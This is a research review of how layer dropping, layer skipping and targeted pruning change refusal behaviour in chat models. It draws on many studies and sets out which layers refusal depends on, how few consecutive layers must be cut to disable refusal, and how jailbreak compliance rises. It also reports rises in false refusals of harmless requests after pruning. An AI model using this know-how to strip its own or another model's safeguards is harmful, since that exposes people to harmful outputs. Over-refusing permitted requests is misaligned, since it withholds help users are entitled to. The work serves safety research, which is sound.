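Refusal could be vulnerable to the same kind of demotion. If "I can't" falls from the most likely opening of a response to the third most likely, a model using greedy decoding may start to comply even though it has kept nearly all of what produced the refusal. But in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, English was affected much less than most of the other languages, and researchers usually test refusal in English.

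### Damage is uneven across written skills

Removing a layer can damage some abilities and largely spare others, so the general-damage view is too simple if it treats writing as one ability that either works or breaks. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from three chat models and tested mathematics, coding and summarization. Mathematics and coding scores dropped sharply at particular layers, which differed between models, while summarization mostly held steady. In several of these cases the text stayed fluent.

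They also checked whether the mathematics failures came only from writing long solutions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short sums and looked only at the first token of the answer. Accuracy still fell substantially when they removed layers near the middle, so the model had lost some arithmetic ability as well as its ability to reason at length.

A pruned model that is still fluent but no longer refuses is weaker evidence for the refusal-first view than it seems. Fluent pruned models also lose arithmetic, which does not show that compression targets arithmetic. The refusal-first view is right only if refusal is more fragile than most other written skills.

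After recovery training, how well refusal seems to survive also depends on which ability it is compared with. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from the same Llama model and retrained it on answers written by the original. The retrained model kept nearly 90% of its score on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on written tasks. If such a model kept 70% of its refusals, refusal would have declined more than multiple-choice performance but less than performance on written tasks.

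### Broken text can look safe

Severe general damage can lower measured harm. In *Beyond Perplexity* (2024), Xu, Gupta and colleagues used four pruning methods to remove 10% to 60% of the weights from the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 and Tülu-2, which is Llama-2 fine-tuned on instructions. They then gave the models prompts likely to draw out toxic or biased text and scored the responses with classifiers.

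When researchers pruned Llama-2-13B heavily by weight magnitude alone, its toxicity score fell close to zero because its output was, in their words, "not even language," and the classifiers rated the nonsense as harmless. On tests that made the model choose between answers about social groups, bias mostly stayed the same or rose as pruning increased.

This older result concerns toxic continuations, not refusals. The pruning was unstructured or semi-structured (which removes a fixed number of weights from each small group), so the result does not directly test layer dropping. The measurement problem still applies, however. On the general-damage view, harmful compliance could rise at first, because the model stops refusing while it still writes well, and fall later, when it can no longer write a usable harmful answer. A researcher who tested only one heavily compressed model could mistake that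 inability for safety.

### Removing the ability to write harmful answers

The survival view rests on experiments that remove weights involved in harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, the researchers collected harmful answers from versions of each model with refusals disabled and estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers. They excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions, then deleted the top contributors among the rest from the original model.

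They then measured how often the models refused under an attack that writes the start of the model's answer. The table gives results for versions that lost at most five points of accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Includes safety training | 35% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Includes safety training | 87% | 99% |
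| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, final version | Includes safety training | 87% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Instructions only | 40% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 40% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 19% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 23% | 13% |
| OLMo-3-7B | None | 33% | 8% |

The researchers say that refusal rises in models with alignment training and falls in models without it. The rise holds throughout their results, but the fall has clear exceptions. Refusal more than doubled in the Qwen2.5-32B base model, whose pretraining data they think already included examples of refusal, and it doubled in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

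A model that refuses more after pruning may have lost some of its ability to write harmful answers, or it may just have become more cautious. To separate the two, the researchers also disabled refusal in the pruned models. Within the same limit on lost accuracy, harmfulness scores were still 82% lower than without pruning in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 95% lower in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but only 12% lower in Mistral-7B-Instruct. So pruning seems to have damaged the ability to write harmful answers in the two models with safety training, while in Mistral it mostly added refusals.

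General ability declined modestly. In the main version of pruned Llama, factual recall fell from 68% to 64%, the average on a set of reasoning tests fell from 63% to 58%, and instruction following declined most.

False refusals were a bigger problem. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about personal finance rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of these questions, but the 14B model began 73% of its responses with an apology. It also refused 99% of requests to explain why something was harmful, up from 1%.

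*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* reached a similar result with a different method. The researchers collected a model's own safe and unsafe responses and scored the weights to find those much more active in the unsafe ones. They removed a tenth of the weights from one matrix and recalculated the scores, repeating this until they had removed about 3% of the total. At each step they kept the versions that best preserved safe responses while making unsafe ones less likely.

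For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, and the rate of unsafe responses fell from 22.8% to 1.2%. False refusals doubled, from 22.7% to 46.0%, and a judge's rating of general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. The gap between the two refusal rates still grew, from 33 points to 47, so the model had not simply started refusing everything at random. (The harmful and harmless prompts came from different test sets, which makes the gap approximate.)

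Pruning does not always increase false refusals. The researchers also pruned a version of Llama-3 whose safety training had been weakened by later fine-tuning. Its unsafe responses fell from 20.2% to 3.7% and its false refusals from 43.0% to 24.3%. But its usefulness dropped from 8.61 to 7.13, a larger loss than in Mistral.

Pruning did not seem to affect how well Mistral understood harmful requests, since the pruned model predicted the text of unsafe prompts about as well as before. But it made the first token of an unsafe answer less likely and typical refusal phrases more likely at the start of the response. Refusal could weaken if the opposite happened and refusal phrases became less likely. This suggests that small changes in the ranking of opening words can make a model either more or less likely to refuse.

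### What each view predicts for ordinary compression

Both of these pruning studies chose weights by their part in harmful answers and took steps to protect other behavior, so neither used an ordinary compression method. They show that pruning can strengthen refusal, but they give little reason to expect this from a method that removes a fifth of a model using scores computed on Wikipedia text.

The lack of refusals in ordinary calibration text does not settle the matter either, since that text contains few harmful answers too.

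The effect of layer dropping depends on where the relevant weights are. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, the researchers looked for the fewest consecutive layers they could prune to disable refusal as thoroughly as pruning refusal-related weights throughout the model. In three models, five to seven layers were enough, or 11% to 16% of the depth. The ability to write harmful text was much more spread out, and pruning a run of a quarter of the layers never disabled it. In the two Qwen models, even half the layers were not enough.

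If this pattern is general, dropping a few layers could remove refusal but is unlikely to remove the ability to write harmful text without severely damaging the model. The survival view would then predict that refusal persists when the layers it depends on remain, and would give little reason to expect it to rise. The refusal-first view predicts a steep fall when a redundancy score happens to select those layers for removal. The general-damage view predicts that refusal will fall about as much as comparable written skills, whichever layers are dropped.

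Model size also limits the survival view. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, the researchers could not separate harmful writing from general ability at 1.5B parameters, could do so only with a significant tradeoff at 7B, and did best at 14B and 32B. The view is therefore of little use for very small models such as those of Dhoka and colleagues, in which refusal fell in every family after layer dropping.

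A finding that MLP pruning hurts refusal more than attention pruning would fit both views. Under the refusal-first view, MLP cuts should do more selective damage, because Wei and colleagues found less overlap in the MLP between the weights for safety and for usefulness. Under the general-damage view, refusal should also suffer more from MLP cuts, because removing MLP parts did far more harm to written tasks in the Mistral experiment. To tell the views apart, researchers would have to compare MLP and attention pruning at equal damage to other written tasks.

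The survival view tentatively suggests that removing attention heads could reduce harmful compliance. In Mistral-7B, two thirds of the matrices that *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* selected were attention output matrices, and the rest were the second matrix of the MLP. Removing heads deletes slices of those output matrices. However, the study removed scattered weights within the matrices, and a whole head contains many weights that serve other functions.

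For low-rank factorization, the predictions depend on which patterns are weak on the calibration text. On the refusal-first view, the patterns behind refusal should be among the first removed. On the general-damage view, refusal should decline along with the quality of short written answers as the rank falls, even if multiple-choice scores stay flat. The survival view is right only if compression keeps the patterns behind refusal while removing some of those behind harmful answers. None of the experiments described in this section tested factorization.

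### Observations that would tell the views apart

The most informative experiments would compress a model in several steps by an ordinary method and measure refusal alongside performance on harmless tasks that also need a short written answer.

| Measurement | Refusal goes first | General damage | Refusal survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal compared with short harmless answers | Falls at milder compression | Falls at about the same point | Holds or rises |
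| Refusal compared with random removal that damages writing equally | Lower | About the same | The same or higher |
| Responses to harmful requests the model no longer refuses | Mostly competent and harmful | Increasingly wrong, off-topic or degenerate | Few, and less useful to an attacker |
| Responses to harmless requests | Still good | Worse | Still good, perhaps with more false refusals |

The random-removal comparison has to match damage, not just the number of weights removed, because random pruning usually breaks more of the model.

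Researchers also need a judge that can detect useless text. When the distinct-mechanism researchers tested their pruned models against very long prompts full of harmful exchanges, degenerate text made phrase matching unreliable, and a judge that checked only for harmful content could not distinguish real answers from text copied from the prompt. They relied instead on a score that reflects both willingness to comply and the usefulness of the answer.

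Researchers could adapt the question-by-question method of Wen and colleagues to refusal. They would start with harmful requests that the original model refuses and correctly labels as harmful, and harmless questions that it answers correctly in both written and multiple-choice form. After compression, they would check which requests the model still refuses, which it still labels as harmful, and how highly it ranks a refusal among possible openings to its response. If the model still labels requests as harmful but no longer refuses them, compression has probably lowered the ranking of refusal without erasing it. That would support the refusal-first view only if the model lost refusals more often than it lost correct written answers to the harmless questions.

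## Whether refusal falls further than accuracy when layers are dropped or skipped

Li and Harris provide the best data on whether refusal falls further than accuracy. They scored several shortened versions of the same chat model on harmful requests, multiple-choice tests and written tasks. Their paper introduces a layer-skipping method, SafeDepth, but its comparison of earlier methods is just as relevant here.

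The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. FlexiDepth lets each token skip whole layers in the upper half of the model, while DiffSkip lets tokens skip only the MLP parts. ShortGPT, the Block Influence method of Men and colleagues, permanently deleted eight layers, and LaCo merged layers until 24 remained. WildGuard, a trained judge model, rated the full responses. The harmful prompts included plain requests from HarmBench and human-written jailbreaks, which wrap such requests in text meant to make a model comply.

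| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmful compliance, plain requests | Harmful compliance, jailbreaks | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth | 3.77% | 9.00% | 66.95% | 70.36% |
| FlexiDepth (skips layers) | 11.95% | 55.44% | 65.52% | 65.66% |
| DiffSkip (skips MLP parts) | 11.95% | 45.56% | 63.43% | 63.28% |
| LaCo (24 layers left) | 20.75% | 62.94% | 33.86% | 2.58% |
| ShortGPT (24 layers left) | 70.44% | 87.00% | 30.34% | 2.05% |

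All four methods made the model less safe, but they also made it less capable. To compare the two losses, we can convert harmful compliance into the share of responses that are safe and then calculate how much of each original score disappeared:

loss = (original − new) / (original − c),

where c is the score of a model with no ability at all. For MMLU, c is 25%, the result of guessing. For GSM8K and coding it is zero. The right value for safe responses is unknown. The table below uses zero, which probably understates the loss of safety, since a model with no safety training would still give some harmless answers.

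| Method | Safe responses, plain requests | Safe responses, jailbreaks | MMLU above chance | GSM8K | Coding (MBPP+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiDepth | 8.5% | 51% | 3.4% | 6.7% | 19% |
| DiffSkip | 8.5% | 40% | 8.4% | 10% | 55% |
| LaCo | 18% | 59% | 79% | 96% | 100% |
| ShortGPT | 69% | 86% | 87% | 97% | 100% |

FlexiDepth is the clearest case of refusal falling further than accuracy, but only on jailbreaks. Its loss on plain harmful requests is close to its loss on GSM8K and well below its loss on coding. The plain-request rates are also consistent with a set of only 159 prompts, in which case harmful responses would have risen from 6 to 19. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, FlexiDepth lost 1.3% of its safe responses, less than the 2.1% it lost on MMLU even before subtracting chance accuracy. On WildJailbreak and JailbreakBench Attacks, two more sets of adversarial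 prompts, it lost 36% and 38% of its safe responses, more than it lost on any capability test Li and Harris ran.

In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, removing a small part of Llama-2-13B-chat similarly weakened its resistance to adversarial suffixes much more than its refusal of plain requests.

DiffSkip is weaker evidence that refusal falls further than accuracy. It lost 40% of its safe responses to jailbreaks, but it also lost 55% of its score on one coding test and 61% on another. If only MMLU and GSM8K had been measured, DiffSkip would have appeared to damage refusal far more than anything else.

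FlexiDepth's loss came from quite light skipping. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) tested the official 8B version on 1,000 ordinary instructions and found that it ran 89% of its layers on average and took 2% longer per token than with every layer running.

### Looping text and the layer-dropped models

The safety scores of the ShortGPT and LaCo models are hard to interpret. Taken at face value, the results favor the general-damage view, because both models lost more of their measured ability than of their safe responses.

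On WildJailbreak, 98% of ShortGPT's responses looped. They averaged 1,014 tokens against a limit of 1,024, so the model rarely stopped on its own. The judge also scored it as refusing 76.8% of the harmless questions in *XSTest*, compared with 4.4% for the original. The judge's labels are probably unreliable on looping text, since they would mean that the model refuses three quarters of harmless questions while helping with 70% of harmful ones. Li and Harris report how often each model loops but include the looping responses in the safety scores.

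A response that loops can still be useful, however. DiffSkip looped in 95% of its responses to GSM8K and still got 63% of the problems right, so at least 58% of its responses contained both a loop and a correct answer. Presumably the model solved the problem and then failed to stop. A harmful answer would likewise still be usable if a loop followed it.

ShortGPT's other scores suggest that its responses had little useful content even before they started looping. It solved 2% of the GSM8K problems and none of the problems in two coding tests, so its 70% harmful compliance probably overstates how much it would help an attacker. The same caution applies to LaCo, which looped in 89% of its WildJailbreak responses and did about as badly on written tasks. With a quarter of their layers removed and no repair, the models retain too little ability for a meaningful comparison with refusal.

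### Removing one or two layers

A fairer test would remove few enough layers that the model still works. Azizi and colleagues did this with two small 28-layer chat models, as a control for their study of looped models. They discarded repetitive responses, then measured the refusal gap between harmful and harmless prompts.

| Model | Layers removed | Responses to harmful prompts that passed the filter | Refusal gap | GSM8K |
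|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 99.6% | 0.750 | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 98.1% | 0.731 | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 35.0% | 0.670 | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0 | 100% | 0.540 | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1 | 72.3% | 0.437 | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | 44.2% | 0.394 | 14.2% |

Qwen3-1.7B kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its mathematics score after two layers were removed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 to 47 percentage points. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct showed a similar difference after losing one layer. Azizi and colleagues conclude that ordinary models lose refusal last.

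That conclusion is stronger than the experiment can support. The experiment excluded broken text from the safety results but counted it as wrong in the mathematics results. A short, stock refusal is also less likely to become repetitive than a long answer, so the filter may keep refusals and discard failed attempts at compliance. With two layers removed from Qwen3-1.7B, the refusal figures cover only the third of responses that passed the filter.

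The comparison after removing one layer from Qwen3-1.7B avoids most of this problem, because nearly every response passed the filter. The model kept 97.5% of its refusal gap and 86% of its GSM8K score, but here the interval for the difference includes zero. GSM8K is also a demanding test. The result therefore gives no sign that refusal is especially fragile, but it also doesn't show that refusal survives layer removal better than other short written answers.

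Across all of Qwen3-1.7B's responses, coherent or not, harmful compliance was 8.8% in the original model, 9.6% with one layer removed and 7.3% with two removed. Refusal did not collapse while the model still wrote well. But the tests used plain requests and very small models, and FlexiDepth's largest losses were on jailbreaks. Azizi and colleagues also do not specify which layers they removed, which could matter a great deal.

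Their looped models behaved differently. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking normally applies its layers four times. When they stopped it after two loops, harmful compliance rose from 3.8% to 20.5% while GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.5% to 69.2%, and 99% of its responses to harmful prompts were coherent. The paper emphasizes that harmful compliance became 5.3 times higher, but a ratio of two small rates can be large even when most responses stay safe. On the scale used above, the model lost 17% of its safe responses and 11% of its GSM8K score, which is still disproportionate but much less so than the ratio suggests.

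At one loop, the model kept 24 points less of its refusal gap than of its mathematics score, and the interval excludes zero. Two other Ouro models showed smaller differences in the same direction, with intervals that include zero. Looped models may differ from ordinary models here because they can stop early without losing any weights. A looped model can then still write fluently, so it gives usable answers when it fails to refuse. In an ordinary model, damage to its writing could hide the same loss of refusal.

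### Router-Tuning on Qwen2.5-7B

The most lopsided losses in the paper by Li and Harris come from Router-Tuning, another skipping method. They tested three versions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose routers could skip whole blocks, attention parts or MLP parts.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Harmful compliance, plain requests | MMLU | GSM8K | Coding (HumanEval+) | Looping on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
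| Full depth | 4.40% | 73.57% | 70.74% | 74.39% | 0% |
| Whole blocks | 81.13% | 55.54% | 72.02% | 52.44% | 2% |
| Attention parts | 34.59% | 57.78% | 41.17% | 45.12% | 27% |
| MLP parts | 42.14% | 68.50% | 73.46% | 56.10% | 3% |

The whole-block version lost 80% of its safe responses on plain requests. It lost 37% of its MMLU score above chance and 30% of its coding score, while its GSM8K score rose slightly. Looping cannot explain the loss of safe responses, since only 2% of its WildJailbreak responses looped. The MLP version lost 39% of its safe responses, 10% of its MMLU score above chance and 25% of its coding score. In the attention version, safe responses, MMLU and coding all fell by roughly a third and GSM8K fell by 42%, so safe responses did not fall further than accuracy.

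These figures would be the best evidence for the refusal-first view if skipping had caused them, but the computation figures make that doubtful. Li and Harris count the matrix operations each model performs, including those for reading the prompt. On WildJailbreak, the MLP version's responses were almost the same average length as the original's (636 tokens against 635), but it used about 2% more computation. It should have used much less if it had skipped many MLP parts. Either the model skipped very little, or the software still performed the operations it was supposed to skip. The other two versions also seem to have saved no computation after adjusting for response length.

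A router can end up skipping much less than intended. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* trained another method, SkipGPT, with a target of running 80% of the model's parts. Further training of small adapters then changed the activations that the router received, and the finished model ran 97% of its parts. If something similar happened with Router-Tuning, the training would explain the lost refusals better than the skipped layers would.

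### Whether skipping or training causes the loss

All three skipping methods involve training, but none is supposed to change the original model's weights. FlexiDepth trains only its routers and its adapters, the small networks that stand in for skipped layers, according to *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs* (2025). *DiffSkip* (2025) trains a router and keeps the language model frozen. *Router-Tuning* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes training only the routers on a small dataset. *Dr.LLM* (2025), which presents a competing method, states that FlexiDepth and MindSkip, an earlier router method by He and colleagues, need hundreds of thousands of examples.

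Freezing the original weights prevents training from overwriting the part of the model responsible for refusal, but the new parts could still affect refusal. An adapter trained on ordinary instructions and helpful answers could push the model toward answering, regardless of what the skipped layer used to do. Some benchmark scores suggest that these methods changed more than the amount of computation. Scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, rose from 69.3% to 73.0% under FlexiDepth and from 71.2% to 76.8% under whole-block Router-Tuning, which would be surprising if skipping were the only cause.

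Li and Harris tested the trained FlexiDepth model by forcing it to run every layer, first only while processing the prompt, then only while generating the response, and then throughout.

| Layers that run | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | Harmful compliance, *HarmBench* | False refusal, *XSTest* |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiDepth's usual choice | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| All layers while reading the prompt | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
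| All layers while writing | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| All layers throughout | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

With all layers running, the model was about as safe as the original, so its refusal mechanism was still there. The loss of safety came from the paths that skip layers. But those paths include trained adapters, so the test cannot separate the effect of skipping a layer from the effect of training the adapter that replaces it. When Li and Harris removed the adapters in SafeDepth, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 4%, leaving a model too damaged to compare.

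Most of the loss arose while the model was reading the prompt. This makes sense because every token of the response draws on the keys and values the model computed for the prompt. If skipped layers distort those, running every layer during the response comes too late. However, restoring layers only for the prompt more than doubled false refusals on *XSTest*, so part of the gain in safety may have come from refusing more requests of all kinds. The model handled both harmful and harmless requests well only when all the layers ran throughout. (The WildJailbreak percentages fit 96 prompts in the first row and 250 in the others, so small differences between those rows mean little.)

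Li and Harris then restored one layer at a time, from layer 17 to layer 32. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 while the model read the prompt cut harmful compliance from 50.0% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 cut it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 made no difference. Restoring layer 18 only while the model wrote its response had no effect. Restoring some layers made the model less safe, so the amount of skipped computation cannot explain the results by itself. But the percentages are consistent with a set of just 32 prompts. If so, restoring layer 18 or layer 20 prevented about nine harmful responses, and the ranking of layers could easily change with a larger sample.

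A linear classifier trained on the activations at layer 16 already separated harmful prompts from harmless ones quite well, with an AUROC of 0.946. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Yet for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though the classifier at layer 20 had marked the prompt as harmful. Azizi and colleagues found the same mismatch between detection and refusal in their looped models. After one loop, a classifier on the activations of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking had an AUROC of 0.967, compared with 0.986 at full depth, although most of the refusal gap had disappeared.

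Skipping layers seems to leave the model's recognition of harm largely intact but to damage the step from recognition to refusal. Skipping a single layer rarely changed the outcome, though. When Li and Harris skipped one later layer on prompts the model had refused, the model switched to harmful compliance in 6 of 176 combinations of prompt and layer.

Refusal can also fail when every layer of the language model runs. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, studied three vision-language models, in which a separate encoder turns an image into vectors that the language model takes as input. They took these vectors from an earlier encoder layer than the one used in training. Given harmless images and harmful text, the models became more likely to give harmful answers, and the answers stayed coherent. They attribute this to safety training that never covered such vectors.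 Further safety training on the earlier layer's output reduced attack success by up to 48%.

That result makes another explanation for the skipping results more plausible. Skipping a layer may reduce refusal more by giving later layers unfamiliar activations, to which they no longer respond with a refusal, than by removing the layer's own contribution to refusal. Permanently dropping layers would create the same problem.

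### Training a router to keep refusals

SafeDepth keeps Llama-3-8B-Instruct frozen and tries to learn which layers each token can skip safely. Li and Harris first train an adapter for each layer to imitate that layer's output. If h is the vector entering the layer, the adapter returns

h + U σ(D · norm(h)),

where norm rescales the vector, D compresses it to a much smaller size, σ is a nonlinear function and U expands the result again. Training minimizes the distance and the angle between this output and that of the real layer.

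In the next phase, they train the router and adapters together on Tulu-v2, a collection of ordinary instructions and responses. The training rewards correct next-token prediction and agreement with the full model's predictions, and it penalizes running layers. The resulting model is a second test of skipping optimized without regard to safety. It scored 67.8% on GSM8K, less than three points below the original. But training to match the full model on general instructions did not preserve its refusals under attack. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 46.8% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 8.33% for the original.

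In a final phase, Li and Harris train the router for safety. When the model gives a harmful answer, they reverse the router's decision at one layer for every token of the prompt and generate a new response. If the response becomes safe, they repeat the test one token at a time to find which decisions mattered. They also look for cases in which skipping a layer makes the answer safe. They count a change as successful only if the new response is complete and not degenerate. If no single change works, they try combinations.

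The router gives each tested change a score. For each request, training minimizes

−log( S / T ),

where S is the sum of exp(score) over the successful changes and T is the same sum over all the changes tested. This pushes the scores of successful changes above those of the others. A second term preserves decisions that already led to safe and useful responses, including answers to harmless requests. The finished router makes its choices directly, without generating trial responses.

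| Measure | Full depth | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, *HarmBench* plain requests | 3.77% | 11.95% | 5.72% |
| Harmful compliance, *HarmBench* jailbreaks | 9.00% | 55.44% | 25.25% |
| Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% | 30.21% |
| False refusal, *XSTest* | 4.40% | 12.00% | 4.00% |
| MMLU | 66.95% | 65.52% | 58.79% |
| GSM8K | 70.36% | 65.66% | 66.64% |

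SafeDepth was safer than FlexiDepth on all five sets of harmful prompts, without refusing more of *XSTest*'s harmless questions. It recovered most of the lost safety on plain requests, but it still complied with harmful jailbreak prompts nearly three times as often as the original model. It improved least, in relative terms, on WildJailbreak, even though its final training phase used other prompts from that dataset.

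SafeDepth lost 18% of its safe responses on the *HarmBench* jailbreaks, compared with 51% for FlexiDepth, but it lost 19% of its MMLU score above chance, compared with 3.4% for FlexiDepth. Two methods that skip layers of the same model can damage refusal and knowledge in very different proportions, depending on which behaviors their training preserves.

Skipping layers also saves less computation when it makes the model stop refusing. SafeDepth used 30% less computation than the original model on GSM8K but 35% more on WildJailbreak, because the original usually gave a short refusal there, while SafeDepth's responses were about twice as long.

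## Whether the layers judged redundant are the ones refusal depends on

The layers scored as redundant may or may not be the ones that refusal depends on. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, but often on 32-layer models, so the results can be compared. This section numbers layers from zero, so a 32-layer model has layers 0 to 31.

### The layers that scores discard

Men and colleagues list the layers that Block Influence selected in four base models.

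| Model | Layers in total | Layers removed | First to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 21–29 | 27 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 32 | 22–30 | 26 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 26–35 | 33 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 40 | 26–35 | 32 |

Each time, the score selected one block of consecutive layers that starts about two thirds of the way through the model and ends before the final layer.

Men and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. In a model with random weights, the length of the residual stream grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers passed, while each layer's output stays about the same size. The relative size of layer n's contribution is therefore

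‖f(x)‖ / ‖x‖ ∝ 1/√n,

and later layers turn the vector less and less. On this argument, late layers would look redundant even in a model that has learned nothing. Trained models show the same pattern, but a low score is weak evidence that a late layer does nothing for refusal.

Gromov and colleagues found much the same in seven base models. The most similar blocks lay deep in the network, and blocks that included the final layer were among the least similar. The Qwen models were an exception, with some highly similar blocks near the start. When Gromov and colleagues used their simpler rule of cutting the deepest layers except the last, Llama-2-70B did badly until they retrained it. The late layers therefore contributed to performance, though a little retraining could make up for their loss on multiple-choice tests.

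Lu and colleagues cut the final layer too. They removed eight of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, by several rules and gave every version the same brief retraining. Average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests was 63% for the original model and 53% without the last eight layers. It was 48% when they chose layers by a gradient score, 41% by Block Influence and 31% at random. For the model without its last eight layers, retraining the output head and the last three remaining layers, instead of small adapters, raised accuracy from 53% to 58%. They tested knowledge, common sense and perplexity, but not refusal.

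The same experiments show that a score can judge different layers redundant in the same model, depending on the number of calibration samples. Raising that number from 10 to 30 changed which layers the gradient score picked, and average accuracy after pruning rose from 36% to 55%.

### Cutting runs of layers to see where refusal fails

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, removed layers to find which ones refusal depends on. They tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. For each request, they removed runs of neighboring layers, up to about half the model, and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answer was harmful. If it was, they gave each layer in the removed run one point. They call the layers with the most points safety layers.

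These layers were mostly early, and almost none of the later layers scored. In a related experiment with a different set of harmful requests, the highest-scoring layers were 4 to 6 in Llama-2-7B and 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B.

Zhao and colleagues' counting method could have produced this result, depending on how they ran the search. They write that they stopped at the first harmful answer. If they started at layer 1 and moved deeper, they would have tested late runs of layers only on requests for which no early cut had worked. Their printed algorithm, however, has no such stop and tries every run.

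Without the stop, the count does not favor early layers. In a 32-layer model, layers 5 and 27 are each in 75 of the permitted runs, and layer 16 is in 151. If every run were equally likely to produce a harmful answer, the scores would peak in the middle and fall off equally on both sides, so an early peak would be a real finding. It is unclear from the paper which version produced the published scores.

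In a separate experiment in the same paper, which does not depend on the search order, Zhao and colleagues retrained one layer of Mistral-7B at a time to make the model refuse. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 85% to 12% when they retrained layer 4 and to 19% when they retrained layer 13, but only to 78% when they retrained layer 26. This supports the idea that late layers have less influence on refusal. It gives little reason to single out layers 2 to 6, because retraining layer 13 worked nearly as well as retraining layer 4.

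A more serious gap in the removal experiment is that Zhao and colleagues ran no capability benchmark on the cut models. They measured helpfulness only after their defense, which retrains layers and removes none. They also note that some early layers are crucial for understanding the prompt, so a cut model might stop refusing because it no longer understands the request. One of their examples suggests this happened. A cut Llama-2-7B was asked how to siphon gas discreetly and advised finding a gas station and filling up the tank, which the judge counted as a successful attack.

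An added safety message also complicates the Mistral result. Mistral-7B complied with 65% of plain harmful requests without the message, so Zhao and colleagues used it to tell Mistral and other weakly trained models to be safe. Removing layers 2 to 6 may have damaged Mistral's ability to follow that message more than it damaged any refusal mechanism of the model's own.

### Where harmful and harmless prompts diverge

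Researchers can also look for refusal without removing any layers, by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, identified a small group of consecutive middle layers that they consider crucial for distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, report these as layers 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-chat, 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini, all of which have 32 layers.

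*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compares two cosine similarities at every layer, one between the activations for two ordinary prompts and the other between those for an ordinary and a malicious prompt. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two similarities were close in the lower layers. A gap appeared in the middle layers, widened steeply and then leveled off.

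Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they edited prompts word by word to make harmful and harmless versions. The activations stayed similar through layer 10 and differed clearly from layer 11 on. But the layers they had identified by removal, 2 to 6, come well before that point. The most likely explanation is that early layers do general processing that later layers need to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. If so, removing the early layers stops refusal even though they have no special role in it.

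Divergence alone does not show that refusal depends on a layer either. Lee and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts using activations from chat models and from their base models, which had no safety training. The AUROC was 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models and 0.907 to 0.944 for the base models. Most of the ability to separate the prompts therefore comes from pretraining, and a model can have it without refusing anything.

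### Copying weights into models that do not refuse

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) took the opposite approach to pruning: they copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, and counted how many refusals came back. They tested two pairs of models, one built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (28 layers) and the other on Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers). They used only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered, up to 30 from each of three test sets, and read every response by hand.

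| Weights copied | DeepSeek pair, refusals out of 30 on each set | Llama pair, refusals out of 30 on each set |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP parts | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| All attention parts | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| First half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |
| MLP parts of layers 8–11 | 7, 3, 10 | 2, 0, 1 |

(The sets are TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, in that order.)

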